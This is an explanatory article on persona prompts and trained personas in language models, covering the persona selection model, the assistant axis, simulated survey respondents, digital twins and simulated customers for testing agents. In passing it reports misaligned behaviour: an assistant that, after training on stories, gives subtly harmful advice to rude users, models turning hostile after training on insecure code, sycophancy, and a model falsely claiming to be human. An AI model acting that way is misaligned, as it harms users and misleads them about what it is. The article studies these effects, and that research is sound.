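# Giving a language model a human persona: effects on its feedback, and the risk of tolerating abuse

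## What happens when a language model is told to be a person?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and most people meet them as a polite AI assistant. The character a model speaks as is called its persona, and the assistant is the default. An instruction that sets a different persona, such as "respond as a commenter on this forum would", is called a persona prompt. Developers can also train a different persona into the model.

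People give models human personas for three purposes. Researchers use them in place of people, for example to answer a survey as a retired teacher in Ohio (a simulated respondent) or to play the customer while engineers test another AI system (a simulated user). Some users want advice in a human voice, often because they suspect the default assistant is too nice. Companies offer companion characters, which are personas for friendship, romance or role-play over many conversations. Too much agreeableness in a simulated respondent spoils a researcher's data, and in an adviser or companion it can hurt the user.

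### From next-word prediction to an assistant

Developers first train a neural network to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. This stage is called pretraining. The trained network computes a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of every token that could follow the first n tokens. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats. A model with only this training is called a base model.

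A base model predicts how a document continues. Suppose Mara writes that she will put $40,000 of savings into a café that serves only breakfast cereal, and asks what people think. The likely continuation is a reply from another member if her text looks like a forum thread, or from her grandmother if it looks like a letter to her. To predict either reply well, the model needs some representation of the person writing it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, compares the base model to an author who has to work out the psychology of the characters in a story.

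In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a simple way to turn a language model into a chatbot. A program alternates the model's text with the user's, and a hidden preamble at the top describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is then the reply such an assistant would give.

In post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Whoever deploys the model can also add a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, which is often where persona prompts go. Developers train models to treat system prompt instructions differently from user instructions, but *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) notes that this ranking is unreliable when some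 kinds of instruction conflict.

### What a persona prompt changes

To the model, a persona prompt is more text to predict from. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the idea as a formula for human dialogue, which a good base model approximates:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c is the context so far, and z is the unstated speaker, including their beliefs, mood and goals. The probability of a reply is the average of the probabilities that each possible speaker would give it, weighted by how likely each speaker is given the context.

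Mara's café shows how this works, with invented numbers and only two possible speakers. An encouraging friend opens with a criticism 10% of the time, and an experienced café owner does so 70% of the time. If the context makes the two equally likely, the probability of a critical opening is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.40. Adding "reply as someone who has run three cafés" might change the speaker probabilities to 0.1 for the friend and 0.9 for the owner, which raises the probability of a critical opening to 0.64. The prompt makes a kind of speaker that the model could already imitate more likely, without changing the model's parameters.

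Post-training can change how every character talks. If it has made the model gentler with users, the friend might open with criticism 5% of the time and the café owner 30%. The probability that a reply opens with criticism is then 17.5% without a persona prompt and 27.5% with one. The prompt still raises the probability, but the reply is less likely to open with criticism than the base model's was without a persona. A test that only compares answers with and without the prompt would miss this overall drop.

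Kang and colleagues argue that post-training also loosens the tie between context and speaker, p(z | c), because developers want one consistent voice, and they report that base models imitate human dialogue better. But post-trained models still respond to personas. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how far the odds of a forced-choice answer moved before and after post-training in seven pairs of small open models. The average effect after training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its earlier size. In one model, OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of stating a gender in every type of task. A stronger response to a persona is not necessarily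 a more human one, since choosing the more responsive version of a model sometimes worsened the match with survey answers.

The persona assigned to a language model does affect what it writes. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) reports on 145,090 posts and comments by AI agents with assigned personas. A classifier given only the text picked the right persona out of 43 in 32.6% of cases, against 2.3% by chance. This is good evidence that the personas differ from one another, but not that any of them resembles a real person.

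### Personas from prompts and personas from training

A prompted persona comes from an instruction in the model's context. If the prompt is removed, the instruction is gone, though the earlier conversation may still contain traces of the character. Training changes the model's parameters, so a trained persona appears without any instruction, and a user may have no way of knowing that someone put it there. Companion characters can combine prompting and training.

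Training can also shape a character by accident. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving each other advice. In 100 of them, the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Nobody told the assistant to be spiteful or that the stories had anything to do with it. After training, the default assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. Without this training, the model's rate with rude users was 0.3%.

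The timing of the training also matters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests whether developers can build the desired character into a model from the start of pretraining. By the end of pretraining, that model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap that could easily be chance. Most of the difference appeared only after post-training.

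### Models as role-players

The best-known account is that a chatbot is always playing a part. Shanahan and colleagues proposed it in 2023 as a way to talk about chatbots in ordinary psychological terms without crediting them with human minds. They refine the idea using the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object will answer yes-or-no questions consistently, but it has not necessarily settled on an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the earlier replies equally well. On their view, the model similarly keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the conversation goes on. Their paper concerns base models, and they say it is unclear how later training affects this account.

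The persona selection model addresses that gap. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it owes much to earlier writers, including Shanahan. They propose that pretraining gives a model a distribution over characters, including many hypotheses about what "the assistant" might be like. Each post-training example then acts as evidence, adding weight to the hypotheses that predicted the rewarded reply and reducing the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so context can shift it. On this view, one can predict what the system will do by asking what the assistant character would do.

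This account helps explain some odd results. Models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people, and a model trained to use archaic bird names claimed that the United States has 38 states. In each case, the model seems to have inferred what sort of character would act that way. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the model doesn't become broadly hostile, presumably because complying with a request doesn't suggest malice. The account also covers why an assistant sometimes talks as if it were human, as when a Claude model told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

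In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *The persona selection model*, one reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. The reader argued that most people who write insecure code are careless, so a model that stayed friendly after training on such code would also have fit the theory. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples looked malicious rather than careless, and that the opposite result would have been hard to explain for the bird names. The critic disputed the first point and largely granted the second. The critic's request for predictions made in advance still seems right, because most of the evidence in the post came before the theory was named.

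(Correction: the last sentence above should read "The critic's request for predictions made in advance still seems right, because most of the evidence in the post came before the theory had its name.")

Later evidence is mixed on the idea that post-training selects from characters already present in the model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3 and extracted patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as malice and sycophancy after only 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early patterns to the finished assistant's activity still shifted its behaviour, which fits the idea. The spiteful advisers of *Story Imprinting* fit it less well, as that paper points out. On a simple reading of the theory, an assistant that writes a story about a spiteful person has shown only that it can write stories.

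Marks and colleagues leave open whether the assistant character accounts for everything. The possibilities range from a network that has its own goals and wears the assistant as a mask to a neutral simulator in which all the goals belong to the character. One of their experiments bears on human personas because the assistant's preferences affected text that was supposed to come from someone else. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in the user's voice, in which a coin flip would decide between a task Claude tends to prefer and a harmful one. It wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the one that led to the harmful task 1% of the time. Across many such setups, the base model wrote the two outcomes about equally often.

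### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models represent their default assistant internally. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, recorded its average internal activity in each role, and looked for the main way these averages differed. Roles such as consultant and reviewer were at one end of this dimension, and roles such as ghost and bard were at the other. The default assistant was close to the consultant end. They defined the assistant axis as the direction from the average activity across roles to the default assistant's activity.

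A model told to play a role often still identifies as an AI. When Qwen 3 32B was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its activity away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Conversation alone can cause a similar shift. The models stayed near the assistant end during coding but moved away from it during emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Models farther from the assistant end also tended to give more harmful answers on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. Distance does not fully explain the harmful answers, because the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant end and the demon gave more of them.

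*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found something similar at the level of internal features in two small models. Personas set by "You are X" kept a core of features associated with the assistant, but characters in stories the model wrote did not. Asking a model to be a café owner may therefore differ from asking it to write a scene with a café owner in it. It is uncertain how far any of this extends to the largest commercial models. Language also makes a difference, because *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports a weaker match with the English axis in languages that have little training text.

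### Three meanings of "realistic"

These accounts concern where a character comes from. Whether its feedback is realistic is a separate question, and "realistic" has three meanings that are easy to confuse.

Realism can mean matching a population's answers. Suppose 600 of 1,000 adults in Mara's town would advise against the cereal café. A model that answers as each of them is realistic in this sense if about 600 of its answers also advise against it. That may be all a market researcher needs, but *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) warns that individual errors can cancel out in the total. If the model assigned its 600 objections at random, the total would still be exactly right, but its answers would match those of the actual people only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

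Matching one person's answers is harder. Mara might want to know what her sister Ruth, a cautious retired accountant, would say. That description fits many people, and Kang and colleagues point out that two runs from the same short description can invent incompatible details without the model making an error. They suggest specifying the character with a long life story or samples of the person's own conversation.

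Or Mara may want to hear what is wrong with her plan. "Realistic" then means as candid as a person would be, that is, as willing to state criticism or disagreement plainly. Candid criticism can still be wrong. A persona with a café owner's blunt manner may say the rent is too high without knowing what the rent is. The standard also depends on which person is meant, because a stranger on a forum will usually be harsher than a friend at dinner. This meaning can conflict with the previous one, because if Ruth never criticises her family, a perfect imitation of her will praise the café.

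Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user when accuracy or good judgement calls for disagreement. Praise for a sound plan is not sycophantic, so researchers need an independent assessment of the plan before they call a kind reply a failure. They can express how much a persona changes candour with an effect size such as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. A persona could produce a large d on ratings of bluntness and still make the model's advice to Mara about her $40,000 worse.

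## Do simulated respondents answer as real people do?

Researchers test whether a model matches a population or a particular person by giving the model and some people the same questions and comparing the answers. In one early test, researchers gave GPT-3 demographic backstories from an American election study and had it answer as each participant. According to the review in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the simulated answers correlated with the human ones at 0.90 to 0.94. Market researchers soon adopted the idea, since companies spend billions of dollars a year on consumer surveys.

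Later results are much less uniform. They depend on how the researcher asks for an answer and, above all, on what the score rewards.

### Getting a rating out of a model

Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, tested simulated consumers against 57 real surveys about ideas for personal care products. Seven of the nine authors work at PyMC Labs, a consultancy that has released the method as software, and the other two work at Colgate-Palmolive. Both companies stand to gain if simulated consumers prove accurate.

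Each survey showed 150 to 400 people in the United States a slide with one product idea and asked how likely they were to buy it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The surveys had 9,300 participants in all. For each participant, the researchers told GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash to impersonate someone with the same known demographic details, such as age, gender and income, then showed the model the same slide and asked the same question. Both models are now several generations old.

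The researchers tried three ways of getting a rating. In the first, direct rating, the model replies with a single number. In the second, follow-up rating, the model writes a short reply in character. A fresh copy of the model is then told that it is an expert in rating scales and converts the reply into a number.

Semantic similarity rating, the method the paper introduces, uses the same written reply but no second chatbot. A separate program turns the reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. It compares this with the embeddings of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The closer the reply is to a statement, the more probability that rating gets:

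p(r) = (s(r) − s_min) / Σₖ (s(k) − s_min)

Here s(r) is the similarity between the reply and the statement for rating r, and s_min is the lowest of the five similarities. If the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.62, subtracting 0.50 leaves 0, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.12, which add up to 0.40. Dividing each by 0.40 gives probabilities of 0%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. A reply such as "I'd probably buy it" can therefore count partly as a 4 and partly as a 5. The main results are averages over six sets of reference statements.

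### Two scores that measure different things

Maier and colleagues scored the simulated panels in two ways. Distribution similarity asks whether the simulated ratings have the same overall pattern as the real ones. For each rating r, let F(r) be the share of answers at or below r. The score is 1 minus the largest gap between the human and simulated shares, a gap that statisticians call the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

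K = 1 − max |F_human(r) − F_model(r)|

If 30% of people and 45% of simulated respondents answer 3 or lower, and no other gap is larger, the similarity is 0.85.

Correlation attainment asks whether the simulation puts the products in the right order. The researchers correlated the products' average ratings from people with their average ratings from the model. But the real averages were so close together, at about 4.0 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, that a second survey of different people would have ordered the products somewhat differently. To estimate how differently, the researchers randomly split each survey's participants in half 2,000 times and correlated the two halves. Attainment is the first correlation divided by the second:

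ρ = E[R(human, model)] / E[R(human, human)]

If the two human halves correlate at 0.80 and the model correlates with one half at 0.72, attainment is 90%. The paper describes this ceiling as a form of test–retest reliability, although no participant took a survey twice. Attainment can exceed 100% because chance affects both human halves. A simulation that predicted each product's true appeal exactly would correlate with one half at √0.80, or about 0.89, and score 112%.

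These are the results with full personas and the original product slides:

| Method | GPT-4o: attainment | GPT-4o: similarity | Gemini 2.0 Flash: attainment | Gemini 2.0 Flash: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 82% | 0.26 | 80% | 0.39 |
| Follow-up rating | 85% | 0.72 | 92% | 0.59 |
| Semantic similarity rating | 90% | 0.88 | 91% | 0.80 |

Direct rating did badly on distribution similarity because the models nearly always replied with a 3, while most real participants chose 4 or 5. Its attainment was still about 80%, because the models gave their occasional 2s and 4s to the right products. Letting the models write first fixed much of the distribution problem.

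It is less clear that the embedding step interprets the replies better than a chatbot does. With Gemini, follow-up rating ranked the products just as well. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, found that language models converted text into ratings more accurately than semantic similarity rating did, with scores of 87% for Claude and 83% for GPT-4o. The models' errors varied only about a quarter as much, but they were biased in a consistent direction, which collecting more replies can't correct. The variation was similarly reduced when GPT-4o rated text by Claude, so the reduction doesn't come from a model grading its own writing. Vera Pichardo concludes that the advantage of semantic similarity rating is independence from the chatbot rather than accuracy.

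### What happened without the personas

Maier and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.0 Flash without personas, giving it no demographic details. The distribution of simulated ratings matched the real one more closely (similarity rose from about 0.80 to 0.91), but the ratings were much less useful for predicting which products people preferred (correlation attainment fell from 92% to 50%).

An invented example shows how this can happen. Mara, who is planning the cereal café, asks ten people to rate each of three possible menus, and then runs two simulated panels:

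| Menu | Real people | Panel without personas | Panel with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | five 4s, five 5s (mean 4.5) | seven 4s, three 5s (4.3) | five 3s, five 4s (3.5) |
| Soup | six 4s, four 5s (4.4) | six 4s, four 5s (4.4) | six 3s, four 4s (3.4) |
| Cereal | seven 4s, three 5s (4.3) | five 4s, five 5s (4.5) | seven 3s, three 4s (3.3) |

The panel without personas has an average distribution similarity of 0.87, and across all three menus it gives exactly as many 4s and 5s as the real people did. But it ranks the menus in reverse order, so Mara would open with cereal. The panel with personas rates the menus a full point too low and has a similarity of only 0.40, but it ranks them correctly, so Mara should use it to choose a menu. Neither panel correctly predicts how many people would give cereal a 5, though the one without personas comes closer.

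The real experiment showed a milder version of this pattern. Without personas, Gemini gave nearly every product the same good rating, averaging 3.94 across surveys with a standard deviation of 0.08. With personas, the average dropped to 3.51 and the standard deviation rose to 0.42. The researchers suggest that a model without a detailed persona is generally positive and underuses the product information.

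The size of the effect is uncertain. The figures of 92% and 50% each come from the set of reference statements that worked best in that condition. Averaged over all six sets, attainment fell from 91% to 16% without personas, and with follow-up rating it fell from 92% to 64%. When the models saw only a text description of each product, it fell from 73% to 57% for Gemini and from 83% to 47% for GPT-4o. Personas helped with the ordering in all these comparisons, by 16 to 75 percentage points.

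The make-up of the simulated panels might also explain part of the gain. Each panel matched the make-up of its own survey's participants, so one with many people short of money might have produced low ratings for almost any product. Simulated respondents who were short of money did give lower ratings, as real participants did. The researchers trained a conventional statistical model on half of the surveys, using demographics and coarse product features such as price tier. It reached an attainment of 65% on the rest, which limits how much these factors could explain. GPT-4o with semantic similarity rating reached 88%, so it was also using information in the product descriptions themselves.

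The personas also made the models more critical. Simulated consumers wrote remarks such as "Seems kinda bougie", while real participants often left comments like "It's good". The real participants also gave higher ratings, so on this measure the blunter panel was less realistic. Simulated users who rate AI systems, by contrast, tend to score them too generously.

Maier and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on others. The models reproduced differences by age and income fairly well but were inconsistent on gender, region and ethnicity. The models had probably been trained on many online discussions of products like these, which would not be true for a really new kind of product.

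### Predicting one person's answers

A simulated panel can rank products correctly while mispredicting most individuals' answers. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict individuals' responses with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments. It covers 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, in tasks such as choosing between gambles or judging whether a string of letters is a word.

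The researchers gave each model a transcript and recorded the probability it assigned to what the person did next, rather than asking it to play the participant and comparing answers. The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower scores are better. A model that gave the actual response a 50% chance scores 0.69, and one that gave it 25% scores 1.39. This method needs access to the model's probabilities, and the researchers used three families of open models.

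The persona was a short interview placed before the transcript, with questions and answers about the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where these were available. Adding it made almost no difference, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 (a very slight worsening) to d = 0.02. This was also true in developmental experiments, where behaviour is known to change with age.

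This is a demanding test of a persona because the transcript contains the person's earlier choices in the same experiment. After a few rounds, the model has direct evidence of how cautious this participant is with gambles, and knowing that she is 35 and Dutch may add little. A persona could still help when the model has no other information about the person, as is usual in market research.

Post-training made models worse at predicting people than their base versions, by an average of d = 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. These effects are small by the usual standards, but they are several times larger than the effect of the personas and appeared in almost every comparison. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-trained models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. Similarly, Kang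 and colleagues found that base models are better at imitating human dialogue.

After post-training, models' single most likely answer matched the human one less often. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain this. Post-trained models tend to give the same answer each time, unlike people, but that should not change how often their most likely answer matches the human one. The gap between base and post-trained models was widest in language experiments and reasoning problems. Binz and colleagues suggest that people solve reasoning problems with shortcuts that base models pick up from human text, and that post-training replaces these with correct reasoning.

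Post-training can also make a model more human-like, although developers of assistants train for other goals. Centaur is a Llama model that researchers trained further on an earlier collection of psychology experiments, with data from more than 60,000 participants. On tasks it had not trained on, it predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, by d = 0.28 on average.

### Digital twins

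A digital twin is a simulated respondent that a researcher builds from detailed information about one real person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, thinking skills, money and other subjects. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies and asked the twins the same questions. The studies included 1,784 participants and measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

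For each answer, accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If Ruth answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The researchers also measured, for each outcome, how well the twins' answers correlated with those of the people they represented.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
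|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the full twins and the demographic personas could easily be chance (p = 0.37). The correlation was higher for the full twins, though still weak. Correlation can improve even when accuracy doesn't. For example, two people with the same demographics might rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are one point off, but the full twins put the two people in the right order. As in the product surveys, the added detail improved the order of the ratings more than their level.

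The twins' answers also varied less than the human answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model with no persona than to those of the people they were supposed to represent. They showed more knowledge and better reasoning than the people's answers did. The twins also matched people less well on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and tended to give that answer. This suggests that even a detailed persona may not say what a real friend privately thinks.

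The twins may have succeeded in some experiments because the model had read about those experiments. People tend to stay with a preselected option, and the twins showed this default effect strongly in a famous version of the experiment but didn't show it in a new version.

Changing the setup made little difference. The researchers tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation in any version was 0.232. Twins based on Centaur did worse than those based on GPT, possibly because Centaur is built on an older Llama model or because of the format of the questions. Part of the difficulty is probably that people are hard to predict. A conventional statistical model given the same personal information, plus up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it was predicting, still had a correlation below 0.29.

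### Why the benchmark matters

The people in that study came from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), whose own results sound much better. *Twin-2K-500* surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, for an average of 2.4 hours each, and built twins from most of their answers. The twins predicted the remaining answers, mostly from classic experiments on biases in judgement, with 71.7% accuracy. When the participants answered those questions again a few weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81.7% of the time on the same measure. The paper divides the first figure by the second and reports that the twins reached about 88% of human consistency.

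Dividing by human consistency is sensible, because no twin should have to predict Ruth better than Ruth does. But random guessing scored 59.2% on these questions, and the ratio gives credit for that too:

| | Accuracy | As a share of human consistency | Share of the distance from guessing to human consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 59.2% | 72% | 0% |
| Digital twins | 71.7% | 88% | 56% |
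| The same people, weeks later | 81.7% | 100% | 100% |

A score of 88% therefore means that the twins got a little over halfway from guessing to human consistency. It doesn't show what the persona contributed, because the comparison didn't include a model given no information about the person. Peng and colleagues added that baseline in their new studies. Their twins scored 0.119 higher than random answers, and a model with no persona scored 0.105 higher than random answers, so most of the twins' advantage reflected how people in general answer rather than information about the individual.

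In *Twin-2K-500*, a respectable average also hides large differences between the twins and people on some questions. Both were asked about a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but would prevent a flu with a 10% risk of death. About 45% of the people refused it, compared with 4% of the twins. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number, so the researchers could not reproduce the human tendency to shift estimates towards a suggested figure.

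The best evidence for detailed personas comes from Germany. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running national household survey, using three open models and up to 766 answers per person. They also included the missing comparison with no persona. One of the models was about 65% accurate without a persona, and a full persona raised this by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the American studies. The best correlation across all their tests was 0.590, about three times the American figure.

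Kinzinger and Hartmann think the German survey contains more information that distinguishes people. The choice of test questions probably matters at least as much. They randomly divided one large survey into questions for building the twins and questions for testing them, so the two sets covered the same topics. Most test questions concerned matters such as migration, housing, employment and income, and under 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. A twin built with the facts that Ruth is retired and owns her house can predict a good deal about her income and household. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, which are much less closely related to earlier answers. Mara's question about what Ruth would think of a cereal café is closer to the American test.

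Interviews may produce more accurate twins than questionnaires do. Kinzinger and Hartmann summarise a study by Joon Sung Park's group that built twins from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. On a standard social survey, the twins matched participants' answers 83% as well as the participants matched their own, compared with 74% for personas built only from demographics. Peng and colleagues point out that the data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much of the survey the interviews had already covered.

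### What a persona says and what it does

All of these surveys measure what people say, which doesn't always match what they do. The product study didn't measure whether participants bought anything. Personas raise the further question of whether a model's description of itself in character predicts how it will behave in character.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires about how they intended to act, then tested their behaviour in four tasks measuring risk-taking, honesty about confidence, implicit bias and sycophancy. The sycophancy task was a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions on sycophancy correlated with behaviour at 0.47, about as strongly as intentions correlate with behaviour in people. In separate conversations,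 the correlation was −0.07. Apparently, the models had been acting consistently with answers that were still in the conversation.

The researchers then repeated the test with 30 detailed character descriptions. The personas made the models' self-descriptions more stable from one conversation to the next in three quarters of the combinations of model and task, and more varied in half of them. The link between self-descriptions and behaviour barely recovered. The correlation rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy, and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. None of the nine models that had lost that link regained it.

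The personas therefore changed the models' self-descriptions more reliably than they changed behaviour to match. They may still have changed behaviour in other ways, since Zhou and colleagues found that stating a trait such as risk tolerance shifts a model's choices. But if Mara sets up a persona that describes itself as blunt and impossible to flatter, she has learned very little about whether it will flatter her, and she would have to show it a bad plan to find out.

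### The kind of realism that personas improve

Personas are most useful for matching populations. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) compares simulated answers with and without personas on several measures and finds that personas most clearly improve the match to the overall distribution of answers. Exact matches with individuals also improved but remained limited, and the simulated respondents did not fall into the same clusters as the real ones. In the product surveys, personas made the distribution worse but the ordering much better, so a gain on one population measure doesn't guarantee a gain on another. Personas help more consistently with comparisons, such as which product people like more or which of two people is more worried.

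A persona's content matters more than its vividness. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), describing a person's values produced smaller errors than describing their age, gender, education or nationality. Adding nationality to the values helped only modestly. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) tests personas that a program builds from records of people's behaviour in some other area. These personas rarely predicted demographic groups' answers better than telling the model a single fact about the group, largely because the records were about the wrong subject and the program often guessed people's demographics incorrectly.

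Even for populations, the absolute numbers need checking against real people. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' average answers were off by about a third of a standard deviation, and they estimate that surveying ten people would give roughly the same error. Using twins is cheap and sometimes accurate enough for a first look, but a company that can survey 200 people will learn more by doing so.

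The evidence supports using a persona to match one person's answers only when the persona contains a lot of information closely related to the question, as in the German survey. With only a few demographic facts, the model mostly relies on a stereotype. None of these studies tests whether a persona is as candid as a real adviser. The simulated consumers did criticise products more than the participants did, but shoppers, unlike Mara's sister, have no reason to soften their criticism to spare someone's feelings.

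## Are simulated users as hard to please as real ones?

The simulated shoppers in the product surveys answered one question each, but a simulated user has to hold a conversation and respond to whatever the other side does. Suppose Mara is adding an AI agent to her café's website, meaning a model that can change orders and issue refunds as well as chat. She wants to test it in hundreds of conversations before customers depend on it, and again after every change. Hiring people would be slow and expensive, so developers usually have a second model play the customer. Some also use these simulated conversations to train agents, rewarding whatever works.

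A simulated customer who is too accommodating spoils both uses. If the customer gives an order number before being asked, Mara never finds out whether the agent would have asked. If the customer politely works around a mistaken refund, the agent may pass a test that it would fail with an annoyed person. When the simulated customer also rates the service, excessive praise can hide a bad agent. If the ratings were too high by the same amount for every agent, the harm would be limited, because the better of two agents would still score higher. The greater danger is that the customer's generosity depends on something other than the quality of the service, because the worse agent could then score higher.

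### A test with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and some private facts. The agent has a database, tools for changing it and a policy to follow. The researchers used GPT-5.2 as the agent in 165 tasks. They had 451 people in the United States play the customers, with three conversations per task, and then ran the same tasks with 31 models playing the customer.

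Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them describe behaviour, one describes outcomes and one describes ratings. The scores for people come from comparing groups of participants with one another:

| Score | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern | How much detail the customer gives, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
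| Clarification | Signs of doubt or certainty, questions, pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Outcome | How often the agent succeeds | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Answers to a survey about the conversation | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Each behavioural score averages several simple counts, mostly of words and phrases. For a count with value H among people and M among simulated customers, the score is

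Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used polite wording in 49.0% of its messages and people did so in 15.3%, which gives a score of 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. A simulated customer would score 67 whether it was twice as angry as real people or half as angry, so a low score alone doesn't mean that a simulator is too nice.

For the outcome score, the researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with simulated customers and with people in each band:

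ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in band b and N is the total. The score is 100 × (1 − ECE). For example, if half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the agent might succeed on 80% of the easy tasks with the simulator and 70% with people, and on 40% of the hard tasks with the simulator and 60% with people. The ECE would then be 0.15 and the score 85. The ECE adds the two errors, which would partly cancel in an overall success rate.

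For the ratings score, a model and the human participants filled in the same survey about the same conversations. The score is 100 minus the average gap between their answers, with the gap measured as a percentage of the scale.

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators, but it still scored nearly 17 points below people. Style accounts for about 7 of those points and ratings for about 4. Stronger models were not reliably better at simulating users. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. That fits the finding from Psych-201 that post-training makes models worse at predicting people, although this test included no base models.

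### Patience and praise

People typed less and revealed information more slowly than GPT-4o did when simulating a user. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 29.0% of human messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. When asked for a name and postcode in the air purifier task, the person gave only those and took eight turns to finish the task. GPT-4o answered in full, friendly sentences and finished in three.

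Simulated and real users differ most when the agent makes a mistake. In one airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking, and the person playing the customer eventually repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, learned that a booking was for a different trip, apologised for not knowing the right one, and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong booking anyway. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

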